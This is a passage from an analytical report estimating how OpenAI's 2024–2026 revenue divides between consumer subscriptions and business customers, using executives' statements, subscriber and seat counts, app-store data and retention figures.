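Internal documents from the month before contain a similar number. The New York Times' *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (2024) says that OpenAI expected $2.7 billion from ChatGPT in 2024 and $1 billion from other businesses using OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT's share is 73% of the total. Fortune (2024) repeated both dollar amounts.

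That is close to Friar's 75% but doesn't confirm it, because it splits revenue by product rather than by customer. ChatGPT revenue presumably includes workplace subscriptions, which already had 1 million paid users by September 2024. If those subscriptions brought in $0.2 billion (a hypothetical figure), consumers supplied only 68% of revenue. The documents also contained a forecast, made with several months of the year left, although its total of $3.7 billion was right.

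In April 2026, Friar gave a lower figure for the business share, saying it was about 20% of revenue when she joined in 2024 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*). Both figures could be right if the business share rose between her arrival in the middle of the year and October. But 20% is hard to accept for 2024 as a whole, because the $1 billion in the internal documents is already 27% of revenue before workplace subscriptions are included. Friar was also recalling the number almost two years later, in an interview about OpenAI's turn toward business customers, and a lower starting share makes that turn look bigger. Her October 2024 figure is the better one to use, though the true consumer share may have been slightly lower.

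### The split in 2025

In September 2025 an OpenAI executive told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company was "roughly split 70/30" between consumers and enterprise, according to Business Insider's *Top OpenAI exec dishes at a Goldman Sachs conference*. The split may have described all of 2025, for which the executive expected revenue of about $13 billion, or only the pace in September. The executive also said that revenue would be four times that of 2024. It was 3.5 times, so the 70/30 split may be rounded just as loosely.

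The other figure for 2025 comes from a shareholder meeting in August 2026, more than seven months after the date it describes. Friar said, "We entered the year at 60-40," according to one attendee cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

Statements from the spring of 2026 make Friar's January figure of 40% more believable. In its funding announcement of March 31, OpenAI said enterprise supplied more than 40% of revenue. Denise Dresser, then its revenue chief, repeated this in a post that OpenAI published on April 8, and Friar told O'Brien a week later that the share was 40%. If businesses supplied 40% in January, their share hardly changed over the next three months. It may have been a few points lower in January, and Friar may have rounded up.

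| Date of statement | Period described | Consumer share | Business share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Forecast for 2024 | 73% (all of ChatGPT) | 27% (without workplace subscriptions) | The New York Times |
| October 2024 | Not given | 75% | 25%, by subtraction | Bloomberg |
| September 2025 | Not given | 70% | 30% | Business Insider |
| March 2026 | March 2026 | Less than 60% | More than 40% | OpenAI |
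| April 2026 | Friar's arrival in 2024 | 80%, by subtraction | 20% | O'Brien |
| April 2026 | April 2026 | 60%, by subtraction | 40% | O'Brien |
| August 2026 | Start of 2026 | 60% | 40% | The Next Web |

### Whether "enterprise" includes the API

OpenAI's enterprise category almost certainly included the API in 2026, although OpenAI hasn't published a definition. The March announcement supports its claim of enterprise growth with the number of tokens passing through the API and the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Dresser's post also lists Cursor among existing enterprise customers, and Cursor's code editor runs on models from OpenAI and other developers, which is a typical use of an API.

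The earlier statements are less explicit. Friar's 75% figure in 2024 covered only consumer subscriptions, so the remaining 25% must include the API and everything else. At the Goldman Sachs conference, the executive mentioned 4 million developers and 5 million workplace seats without assigning either to the 30%. But the 70% and 30% shares add up to 100%, so developers' spending must fall in one of them, and it would be odd to count it as consumer revenue.

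Some customers are hard to classify as consumers or businesses. A freelance designer who pays for Plus and uses it for work probably counts as a consumer, and a hobbyist who spends $5 on the API probably counts as a business. Codex users can be either, because individuals can use it through their ChatGPT plans.

It's less clear where licensing revenue from Microsoft belongs. OpenAI may have excluded it and large one-time deals from these percentages, as it did from annualized revenue. If so, the percentages apply to a smaller total than the audited one.

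### Dividing the increase

If consumers supplied 75% of the $3.7 billion in 2024, they paid OpenAI $2.78 billion and businesses paid $0.93 billion. The 2025 amounts depend on whether the calculation uses the September split or the year-end one.

| | 2024 (75/25) | 2025 at 70/30 | 2025 at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer revenue | $2.78 billion | $9.15 billion | $7.84 billion |
| Business revenue | $0.93 billion | $3.92 billion | $5.23 billion |
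| Increase from consumers | | $6.37 billion (68%) | $5.07 billion (54%) |
| Increase from businesses | | $3.00 billion (32%) | $4.30 billion (46%) |
| Consumer growth | | 3.3 times | 2.8 times |
| Business growth | | 4.2 times | 5.7 times |

Business revenue grew faster on either assumption, but it started from a third of the consumer level, so consumers still added more dollars.

Other figures for 2024 barely change the result. Written out, the calculation is

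consumers' part of the increase = (13.07 × *c*₂₀₂₅ − 3.70 × *c*₂₀₂₄) ÷ 9.37,

where *c* is the consumer share of revenue in each year. An error of one percentage point in the 2024 share moves the answer by only 0.4 points, because revenue that year was so small. The same error in the 2025 share moves it by 1.4 points.

| Consumer share in 2024 | Consumers' part of the increase, 2025 at 70/30 | Consumers' part of the increase, 2025 at 60/40 | Business growth |
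|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (Friar's recollection in 2026) | 66% | 52% | 5.3 to 7.1 times |
| 75% (Friar in October 2024) | 68% | 54% | 4.2 to 5.7 times |
| 73% (all of ChatGPT in the forecast) | 69% | 55% | 3.9 to 5.2 times |
| 68% (less $0.2 billion for workplace plans) | 71% | 57% | 3.3 to 4.4 times |

The growth rate of business revenue is much less certain than how the increase splits between business and consumers. The 2024 total was small, but the business base within it is 60% larger if business made up 32% of revenue rather than 20%. A claim that business revenue grew sevenfold in 2025 would therefore rest mostly on Friar's recollection of 2024.

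Starting from 75% of revenue in 2024, consumers account for more than half of the increase if they supplied at least 57% in 2025. The year-end figure of 60% is only three points higher, and payments from partners could erase that margin. According to Zitron, SoftBank and Microsoft paid OpenAI $1.17 billion in 2025. If OpenAI's percentages left out that money and all of it counts as business revenue, consumers' share of the increase would be 59% with the 70/30 split and 47% with the 60/40 split.

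### From a year-end share to a yearly average

The 47% is probably too low, because the 60/40 split at the end of the year doesn't apply to all of 2025. Businesses supplied at most 40% of the year's revenue unless their share was higher earlier in the year, which the 30% reported in September makes unlikely.

The average share for the year has to weight each month by its revenue. About 40% of 2025 revenue came in the fourth quarter, so the weighted average is closer to the year-end share than a simple average of the months would be.

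The executive at the Goldman Sachs conference put the business share of revenue at 30% in mid-September. If the share rose slowly to that level from 25% at the end of 2024, then quickly to 40% by the end of December, businesses supplied 31% of revenue for the year and consumers accounted for 66% of the increase. If it instead rose in a straight line from 25% to 40%, it would have been about 36% in mid-September, businesses would have supplied 34% of the year's revenue, and consumers would have accounted for 62% of the increase. Both calculations use quarterly revenue estimated from later growth reports.

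The September split isn't a firm minimum for the full-year business share. If it described that month alone, the business share was probably lower in the spring. The full-year average could then be 28% or 29% if most of the later shift came in the last weeks of December, and consumers would account for about 70% of the revenue increase.

A figure a little under two thirds fits the dated statements best. It also allows for partner payments. On the straight-line path, with the $1.17 billion set aside as before, consumers still account for 54%.

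### The crossover in August 2026

Business revenue has since overtaken consumer revenue. Friar announced this at the August 2026 shareholder meeting, months before the end-of-year date she and OpenAI had given in the spring. In November, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that most current revenue came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

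Neither statement changes the findings for 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of that year, RTÉ reported, and the 40% from businesses was about $8.6 billion. By the August meeting, the annualized total was $40 billion, according to The Next Web, so an even split would mean $20 billion each from businesses and consumers. On these figures, business revenue grew to about 2.3 times its year-end level in roughly seven months, and consumer revenue to about 1.6 times. Much of the shift toward businesses happened after the period the audited accounts cover.

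The Next Web also reports that revenue rose 20% from June to July 2026, "with business customers up 32%". If that means revenue from businesses, and they supplied half of the total in July, they supplied only 45% in June. The July share would then be a poor guide to the whole year, because it had risen five points in a month.

Two details in that article could mislead. Its headline contrasts enterprise revenue with ChatGPT, although many enterprise customers pay for ChatGPT. It also describes annualized revenue of $40 billion as roughly double that of a year earlier, but the figure in July 2025 was $12 billion, so revenue had more than tripled.

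### Computing capacity as a cause

In her January 2026 essay, Friar gave a single explanation for OpenAI's growth. She wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute", meaning the computing capacity OpenAI can use, which she measured in gigawatts of electrical power.

| Year | Computing capacity | Annualized revenue | Annualized revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
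| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | "$20B+" | $10.5 billion or more |

Kalia, in *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, relayed the claim for Reuters without testing it.

A shortage of computing could plausibly limit revenue, because every answer from a model uses computing. A company that runs short has to restrict how much customers can use, hold back demanding features or delay new products, all of which reduce sales. Friar believes that OpenAI would have won customers faster in all three years if it had had more capacity. As an example of the shortage, she told O'Brien that OpenAI dropped its video app, Sora, in 2026 to make sure its next model had enough computing.

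The yearly figures are weak evidence, though, because three points give only two growth rates. Capacity and revenue both roughly tripled each time, and anything else that tripled would fit just as well. ChatGPT's weekly users, free and paid combined, rose by a factor of 2.8, from 250 million in October 2024 to about 700 million in September 2025, so revenue also tracked the total number of users.

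The match is also less exact than it looks. Friar doesn't say whether her capacity figures are averages or year-end values. Rounding matters too, because if 2024 capacity was 0.55 gigawatts, it would round to 0.6, but annualized revenue per gigawatt would rise to $10.9 billion. Audited revenue per gigawatt, unlike the annualized figure, was $6.2 billion in 2024 and $6.9 billion in 2025.

Revenue could just as easily have driven capacity. Friar writes in the same essay that revenue pays for the next wave of computing and that OpenAI commits money in stages as it sees demand. OpenAI also has to reserve capacity years ahead based on forecasts, and by September 2024 it expected $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. If it bought enough computing for the sales it expected, and the forecast was roughly right, capacity and revenue would have risen together even if OpenAI had never lost a customer to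 a shortage. Friar acknowledges that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage, and in those periods more capacity wouldn't have increased revenue.

Ten weeks later, OpenAI put demand first in its funding announcement, saying that revenue and computing had both grown "as demand for intelligent systems has accelerated". It then described a cycle in which computing leads to better models, more customers and more revenue. That may well be how the business works, but a correlation between two steps in a cycle can't show which one determined the rate of growth.

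The connection between capacity and revenue also depends on what customers buy. API customers pay by the token, so extra capacity directly raises revenue if they want to use more than OpenAI can supply. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee regardless of how many questions they ask, so extra capacity raises subscription revenue only if it leads people to subscribe, stay or move to a more expensive plan. Consumers probably account for more than half of the 2025 increase, so capacity would have had to contribute largely in this indirect way.

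Much of OpenAI's computing doesn't serve paying customers. Of its 2025 payments to Microsoft, its main supplier, $10.59 billion went to research and development and $6.05 billion to the cost of revenue, according to Zitron. Research can bring in customers later by improving the models. About 95% of ChatGPT's weekly users paid nothing as of April 2026, Friar told O'Brien.

In 2025 OpenAI also released GPT-5, and reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, rose from about 2% to 7% of use, according to Business Insider. Reasoning takes more computing per answer, which tends to lower revenue per gigawatt, while the falling cost of running models tends to raise it. Revenue per gigawatt may therefore have stayed nearly constant partly by coincidence. OpenAI spent five times as much on sales and marketing in 2025 as in 2024.

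OpenAI probably couldn't have served its 2025 customers with the capacity it had in 2024. But showing that capacity determined how fast revenue grew would require more detailed data, such as sales before and after a new data center opened, or sign-ups before and after OpenAI relaxed its usage limits. OpenAI hasn't published such data.

### OpenAI's interest in the story

OpenAI has usually discussed its mix of customers while raising money or preparing to sell shares. Friar gave her October 2024 interview in the month the company closed a $6.6 billion funding round. At the time of the Goldman Sachs conference, it was raising billions more at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI claimed that enterprise had passed 40% when it announced a $122 billion round, and by the August 2026 meeting it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its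 planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December Brockman told staff to treat a measure of revenue as the company's "north star" ahead of a listing in 2027.

In 2024 Friar said OpenAI had been "wowed" by growth on the consumer side. By 2026 investors were comparing the company with Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, and a rising business share had become part of OpenAI's pitch. This change in emphasis is a reason to trust the 40% figure less than the 75% figure. If the 40% figure is too high, consumers accounted for more of the 2025 increase than the 60/40 calculation suggests.

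The claim about computing also supported OpenAI's case to investors, whom it was asking to pay for data centers. Friar's figures suggested that each gigawatt would bring in about $10 billion a year.

I doubt the percentages are made up, because a public filing with audited accounts would expose them. Selective disclosure is more likely. When Friar responded to reports of missed internal targets in spring 2026, she said OpenAI was beating its plan "at the highest level" but wouldn't say it had met every target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). The company declined to give revenue figures.

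A change of accounting method could also shift the split. News outlets' September 2026 figure of $70 billion in annualized revenue was $20 billion higher than the figure under OpenAI's usual method. According to Mills, the higher figure came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales for comparison with Anthropic. Customers who buy through cloud providers are mostly businesses. If the extra $20 billion was all business revenue, an even split under the usual method would become 64% business and 36% consumer under the grossed-up one. Friar did not indicate which method she used for her "60-40" split.

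## Consumer subscriptions: subscriber counts, prices and payment data

The number of people paying for ChatGPT roughly tripled during 2025, while the average price they paid hardly changed. At list prices, their subscriptions would have brought in about $8 billion over the year. Consumers paid about $2.8 billion in 2024, based on Friar's statement that they accounted for 75% of revenue. The increase of about $5.2 billion is 56% of OpenAI's total revenue growth.

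The estimate uses a simple formula:

consumer revenue for a year = average number of subscribers × average monthly price × 12.

Consumer revenue can grow because more people use ChatGPT, a larger share of them pay, or subscribers choose more expensive plans.

### Subscriber counts and the paying share

ChatGPT had 15.5 million paying subscribers at the end of 2024 and more than 20 million three months later, according to GuruFocus' *ChatGPT Crosses 20M Paid Users, OpenAI Poised for Record Growth* (2025), citing figures a company spokesperson gave The Information. Weekly users grew faster over the same months, from 350 million to 500 million. hi-tech.ua's *ChatGPT is already used by 500 million users* dates the 350 million to the end of 2023, but that must be a mistake, because ChatGPT had only 250 million weekly users in October 2024.

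About 35 million people, or roughly 5% of weekly users, paid for ChatGPT Plus or Pro by July 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025). PPC Land's *OpenAI hits 900M users* (2026) reports 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users. It listed 9 million paying business users separately, so the 50 million probably doesn't include workplace seats. The company repeated the subscriber and weekly user figures on March 31.

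OpenAI hasn't published a subscriber count for the end of 2025, but its forecasts from the start of 2026 imply one. The Information reported that OpenAI expected Go subscribers to grow about 36-fold to 112 million during 2026, and Plus subscribers to fall 80% to about 9 million. Pro subscribers would double but remain under 1% of the 122 million total. Working backward gives about 3 million Go subscribers, 45 million Plus subscribers and perhaps half a million Pro subscribers at the start of the year. The Plus figure could be off by 2 or 3 million because the forecast of 9 million is rounded.

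| Date | Paying subscribers | Weekly users | Paying share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 15.5 million | 350 million | 4.4% |
| End of March 2025 | More than 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2025 | About 35 million (Plus and Pro) | About 700 million | 5.0% |
| Start of 2026 | About 48.6 million (calculated) | | |
| February 2026 | More than 50 million | More than 900 million | 5.6% |

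Between the end of 2024 and February 2026, the number of subscribers grew 3.2-fold, as weekly users grew 2.6-fold and the share of them who pay grew 1.25-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, so that the two factors add up instead of multiplying, the growth in users accounts for about four fifths of the rise in subscribers.

### Plans and prices in 2025

Plus cost $20 a month. Pro cost $200 a month, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*. It went on sale in December 2024, so almost all of its first year of sales fell in 2025.

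OpenAI launched Go much later, on August 19, 2025, in India, at 399 rupees a month (Aryan 2025). That price includes sales tax, according to TelecomTalk, so at India's standard rate of 18% OpenAI would keep about 338 rupees, a little under $4. The company then extended Go to 170 more countries and made it available worldwide on January 16, 2026, at $8 a month in the United States (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026)). American customers therefore bought no Go subscriptions in 2025.

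Indian users could sign up for a free year of Go from November 4, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025). Those users increased ChatGPT's audience but not its subscription revenue.

One Pro subscriber pays as much as ten Plus subscribers, so Pro has a large effect on the average price. Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT Pro sales are off to a strong start in 2025*, which uses American transaction data, found that Pro customers were 0.7% of paying customers on January 1, 2025, but brought in nearly 5.8% of consumer sales. If 0.7% of subscribers pay $200 and the rest pay $20, the average is $21.26. The mix of plans calculated for the start of 2026 gives $20.90, because the cheap Go plan more than offset a slightly larger share of Pro subscribers. Higher prices therefore explain almost none of the growth in consumer revenue.

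### Subscribers multiplied by price

At list prices, the calculated mix of plans at the start of 2026 would bring in $12.2 billion a year. That is 57% of the $21.4 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, close to the 60% consumer share that Friar gave for the start of 2026. The later count of 50 million subscribers, from late February, would bring in $12 billion a year at $20 a month, or about 48% of annualized revenue, which had passed $25 billion by then.

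Linear interpolation between the subscriber counts for December, March, mid-July and the end of the year gives an average of 30.9 million Plus and Pro subscribers in 2025. At $20 a month each, they would have paid $7.4 billion over the year.

Several adjustments move that figure:

| Adjustment | Effect on 2025 consumer revenue |
|---|---|
| 0.7% to 1.1% of subscribers paid for Pro | +$0.5 billion to +$0.7 billion |
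| Go grew evenly from its launch to 3 million subscribers paying up to $5 | Less than +$0.05 billion |
| A third of subscribers brought in 20% less because of discounts, cheaper countries and taxes (hypothetical) | −$0.5 billion |
| OpenAI deducts app-store fees before reporting revenue | −$0.5 billion to −$1.2 billion |

Apple and Google generally charge 15% to 30% of subscription payments made through their stores. Nelson's *ChatGPT Is the Fastest App to Hit $5 Billion on Mobile* estimates that ChatGPT's mobile apps earned $2.8 billion in 2025 after fees. The last row applies the stores' rates to that amount. If OpenAI reports these payments before subtracting store fees, no deduction applies.

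The adjustments give a range of about $6.2 billion to $8.2 billion. The estimate also depends on when people subscribed. If all 15 million subscribers who joined between the end of March and mid-July had joined at the beginning of April, revenue would have been $0.5 billion higher.

This range is mostly below the $7.84 billion to $9.15 billion that OpenAI's percentages imply. Reaching $9.15 billion with 30.9 million subscribers would take an average price of $24.70 a month. Even with no discounts or fees, about 2.6% of subscribers would have to pay for Pro to bring the average that high. Pro's share of subscribers is around 1% in both Earnest's data and OpenAI's forecasts.

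However, $7 billion would be only 54% of 2025 revenue, and consumers would account for 45% of the increase. The consumer share for all of 2025 was probably at least the 60% Friar gave for the start of 2026, unless OpenAI's percentages exclude payments from partners.

Consumer revenue of about $8 billion in 2025 fits both kinds of evidence reasonably well. Consumers would then have supplied 61% of revenue in 2025 and 56% of the increase, less than the "little under two thirds" that the dated statements alone suggest.

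The 2024 figures are consistent with this method. Consumer revenue of $2.78 billion implies an average of 11.6 million subscribers paying $20 a month, which is plausible for a service that ended the year with 15.5 million.

The subscriber counts may also explain OpenAI's oddly low figure of $1 billion a quarter for late 2024. The Information estimated from the counts that monthly revenue rose from $333 million at the end of 2024 to $415 million three months later. AIN's *OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT grew 30% in three months* (2025) notes that this estimate leaves out enterprise plans and Pro. A monthly $333 million is exactly $1 billion a quarter, so OpenAI may have been describing ChatGPT subscriptions alone. (The increase to $415 million is 25%, not 30%. The 30% is the growth in subscribers.)

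### Consumer revenue by quarter

Consumer subscriptions can't explain most of the jump in OpenAI's revenue at the end of the year. The table compares estimates of total quarterly revenue with the average subscriber count in each quarter multiplied by $20.

| Quarter of 2025 | Average Plus and Pro subscribers | Revenue at $20 a month | Total revenue | Consumer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 17.8 million | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion | 56% |
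| April to June | 26.4 million | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 66% |
| July to September | 36.8 million | $2.2 billion | $3.4 billion to $3.7 billion | 60% to 65% |
| October to December | 42.6 million | $2.6 billion | $5.1 billion to $5.4 billion | 47% to 50% |

From the third quarter to the fourth, total revenue rose by between $1.4 billion and $2.0 billion, but subscriptions added only about $0.35 billion. Even at an average price of $25, they would have added $0.44 billion. The rest must have come from businesses, partners or one-time deals, unless the quarterly totals are badly wrong.

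A fourth-quarter consumer share of about half is below Friar's 60%. Large one-time payments could explain the difference if OpenAI excludes them from its percentages.

### Spending in the mobile apps

Nelson works for Appfigures, a firm that estimates mobile apps' downloads and revenue. Its estimates don't depend on OpenAI's statements, but they cover only payments made through Apple's and Google's stores, so they exclude subscriptions bought on ChatGPT's website.

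By this measure, revenue from the apps rose from $527 million in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025. The increase of about $2.3 billion is a quarter of OpenAI's total revenue increase.

Appfigures calls these amounts "consumer spending", which usually means the full price customers pay, but according to a footnote, its revenue figures exclude store fees unless it specifies otherwise. The estimates also change over time. In mid-December 2025 the firm's figure for the year was $2.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025*. The last two weeks of December would have added only about $0.15 billion, so at least part of the difference must come from a revision.

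Dubach's *Where mobile money goes now* uses what appear to be estimates from Sensor Tower, a competitor of Appfigures. Generative AI apps earned $1.25 billion in 2024 and added $3.5 billion in 2025, and ChatGPT accounted for 40% of their revenue. If the 40% refers to 2024, ChatGPT earned $0.5 billion that year, nearly the same as Appfigures' estimate. If it refers to 2025, ChatGPT earned $1.9 billion, about a third less than Appfigures' estimate.

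Revenue from the apps grew 5.3 times, while total consumer revenue grew about three times. New subscribers were probably more likely than older ones to sign up on a phone, and some existing subscribers may have switched from paying on the website. App revenue growth would therefore be a poor measure of ChatGPT's overall growth.

Ariel, in *ChatGPT Crosses $3 Billion in Mobile Revenue, Cementing AI's Paid Future*, puts monthly app revenue at $99 million in February 2025, $212 million in April and $338 million in December. It more than doubled in the first two months, then rose 59% over the next eight. From January to July the apps earned $1.35 billion, or $193 million a month, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT mobile app makes $2 billion, one $2.91 install at a time*. Subtracting that total from Nelson's annual figure leaves an average of $290 million a month from August to December. Like the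 subscriber counts, these figures show consumer revenue still growing in the autumn, but without a sudden jump at the end of the year.

Ariel also estimates that 10 million to 12 million people were paying through the apps, but warns that the method is inaccurate. The estimate is probably too low, because December's $338 million in revenue would come to $28 to $34 per subscriber, which would require 5% to 8% of them to pay for Pro. Assuming 1% paid for Pro, the apps would have had about 15 million subscribers if the $338 million is what customers paid, or about 22 million if it is what remained after a 30% fee. That would be between a third and a half of ChatGPT's subscribers.

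### How long subscribers stayed

Data from bank cards and emailed receipts can show how many customers keep paying. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* reports one such figure, from Earnest data that the Wall Street Journal published in January 2025. Earnest Analytics' *AI Series Part 3* uses credit card data. In *State of Consumer AI 2025*, Moore and Moore (2025) cite YipitData, which also tracks consumer purchases. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows about 43,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025.

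| Source | Period | Share still paying |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS | Six months | 71% |
| Earnest Analytics | Three months | 89% |
| Earnest Analytics | Nine months | 74% |
| Moore and Moore | Twelve months | 68% |
| YipitData | Six months, to June 2026 | 80% (73% of those also paying for Anthropic's Claude) |

The results aren't directly comparable. YipitData started with everyone paying on one date, including long-standing subscribers, who are less likely to leave than new ones. It also treated some subscriptions as active for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation, and it acknowledges that it may have missed some cancellations. Its 80% retention figure is therefore probably too high for a typical new subscriber. Earnest's nine-month figure is higher than its six-month figure, perhaps because the nine-month figure covers more recent customers. Earnest reports that newer groups of customers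 stay longer and that some customers who leave come back.

Even with good retention, most Plus and Pro subscribers at the end of 2025 had joined or rejoined that year. If 68% of the 15.5 million subscribers from the end of 2024 were still paying a year later, they made up 10.5 million of the 45.5 million total, and the other 35 million were new or returning.

Moore and Moore report that paid ChatGPT subscriptions grew 155% in a year, to about 2.6 times the earlier number. OpenAI's counts imply that the number of Plus and Pro subscribers grew somewhat faster, to 2.9 times. A panel of shoppers may miss some of the growth, especially if it leaves out countries where ChatGPT was newer.

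### Product launches

OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT on March 25, 2025. At its peak, the generator brought in a million users an hour, according to Moore and Moore. ChatGPT's app revenue more than doubled between February and April, and the number of paying subscribers rose from 20 million at the end of March to 35 million in July.

The image generator can't explain the earlier rise from 15.5 million to 20 million, because it came out only a week before that period ended. It probably attracted mainly free users at first, since the paying share was lower at the end of March than in December. The share then recovered, perhaps because some of the new users subscribed to get more images or better models.

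Ariel associates the acceleration in early 2025 with OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5. But the model came out on February 27, initially only for Pro subscribers, so it can't have had much effect on February's revenue.

The hourly sign-ups are better evidence than a match between two monthly figures, because few other causes could bring in a million users in an hour just after a launch. But they show only that people came for the images, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. OpenAI could test whether images also led people to subscribe by comparing subscriptions among users who received the feature earlier and later, or by asking new subscribers why they paid. It hasn't published results from either.

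Payments show which customers bought the Pro plan. If Pro subscribers made up 0.7% to 1.1% of all subscribers, they would have paid $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion in 2025. Many would otherwise have paid $20 a month for Plus, so the net gain was smaller, about $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion, or 5% to 8% of OpenAI's revenue increase. However, some might have paid nothing without Pro, in which case their full $200 a month would count as a gain.

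Go made almost no difference to revenue in 2025. OpenAI introduced it in one country before others, so comparing countries could show whether it attracted new subscribers or drew people away from Plus. OpenAI forecast that tens of millions of Plus subscribers would move to the cheaper plan in 2026.

### Signs of slower growth

Plus and Pro gained about 4.3 million subscribers a month between the end of March and mid-July, but only about 1.9 million a month in the rest of the year. Go, which costs much less, added another 3 million by the end of the year.

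In Europe, the slowdown may have begun in the spring. *OpenAI's 'flatlining' subs in Europe* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Deutsche Bank found no growth in spending on ChatGPT subscriptions over four months in the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy and Spain. The transaction data came from other financial institutions and covered countries with 15% of ChatGPT's users. *Danger Signals for AI* (Dong, 2025) reports that spending grew strongly in June 2024 and rebounded that September, but did neither in 2025. Students using ChatGPT less over the summer could therefore explain a lull in July and August, but probably not the whole slowdown.

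Dong also contrasts 800 million weekly users with 20 million subscribers, which suggests that only 2.5% paid, but the subscriber count was six months older, and the actual share was probably about 5%. Worldwide, subscriber counts and app revenue kept growing after May, so the European figures don't describe ChatGPT's business as a whole. The Decoder's *ChatGPT paid subscriptions reportedly stall in Europe* suggests that free alternatives, such as Google's AI Mode, may have held back subscriptions.

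The Information dates the slowdown in user growth to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users complained that the model was a smaller improvement than they had expected and was colder than GPT-4o. But European spending had stopped growing about three months earlier, so GPT-5 can't have caused that.

OpenAI also tightened its content restrictions in August and acknowledged that people then spent slightly less time on ChatGPT, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI aims for 220 million paying subscribers by 2030*. That month, Google added a popular image generator to its competing chatbot, Gemini. Grant, in *ChatGPT hits a soft patch*, used a panel of more than 15 million people from the research firm Apptopia and found that the number of daily users of the ChatGPT app stopped growing in early September and that users spent less time in it. A similar plateau the previous winter had lasted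 only about a month. None of these sources separates the effect of GPT-5 from the effects of competition and the new restrictions.

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber losses remained a problem (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026)). ChatGPT also missed its revenue target for the year after Gemini gained users in late 2025, according to Chatly's *OpenAI Misses Revenue and User Targets as CFO Raises Concerns*, a summary on a software vendor's website. If so, sales outside ChatGPT must have exceeded OpenAI's plan, because the company's total revenue slightly beat its mid-year forecast of $13 billion. A missed target would also fit the fourth-quarter jump in revenue, to which subscriptions contributed little.

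OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Two months earlier, it had been more specific, saying that January and February 2026 were on track to bring in more new subscribers than any earlier months. The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders told investors that updates to GPT-5 had revived growth.

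The record number of new subscribers doesn't account for cancellations, which could also have been high. The total may have risen by as little as 1.4 million in those two months, from the calculated 48.6 million to just over 50 million. Go became available in the United States in January, so some of the new subscribers were paying $8 a month rather than $20.

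## Workplace subscriptions and the API: seats, usage and prices

Businesses paid OpenAI between $3.9 billion and $5.2 billion in 2025, based on percentages given by its managers, compared with about $0.9 billion in 2024. Most of that money bought ChatGPT seats or use of the API. Seat counts and prices suggest that workplace subscriptions brought in $1.3 billion to $2.0 billion in 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish comparable figures for the API, so estimates of API revenue come mostly from subtracting everything else.

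### Paid seats

OpenAI announces its number of paid seats every few months. In September 2024 it told PYMNTS that it had more than 1 million across Enterprise, Team and Edu (the plan for universities), up from 600,000 in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI reaches three million enterprise users, adds new ChatGPT business features* gives two counts from the first half of 2025. Later counts come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), *1 million business customers* (2025) and funding announcement of February 2026.

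| Date | Paid seats | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 600,000 | PYMNTS |
| September 2024 | More than 1 million | PYMNTS |
| February 2025 | 2 million | The Decoder |
| June 2025 | 3 million | The Decoder |
| August 2025 | 5 million | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | About 5 million | Business Insider |
| November 2025 | More than 7 million | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | More than 9 million | OpenAI |

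Linear interpolation between these counts gives about 1.7 million seats at the end of 2024, 8 million at the end of 2025, and an average of 4.2 million during 2025. The end-2025 figure may be a little high, since OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) still gave the count as "more than 7 million" in December. The average for 2024 was about 0.9 million, if seats grew from about 150,000, the number of employees who had registered for Enterprise by the start of that year.

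Most of the seats at the end of 2025 were therefore less than a year old. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note from the research firm PitchBook, puts OpenAI's enterprise retention at 88% after one year. If that rate applied to seats, about 1.5 million of the 8 million dated from 2024, and new or existing customers added the other 6.5 million during 2025.

Many of OpenAI's business customers must be small. In November 2025 it had more than 1 million, counting every organization that paid for seats or the API. If all of them had bought seats, they would have averaged only about seven each.

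### Plans and list prices

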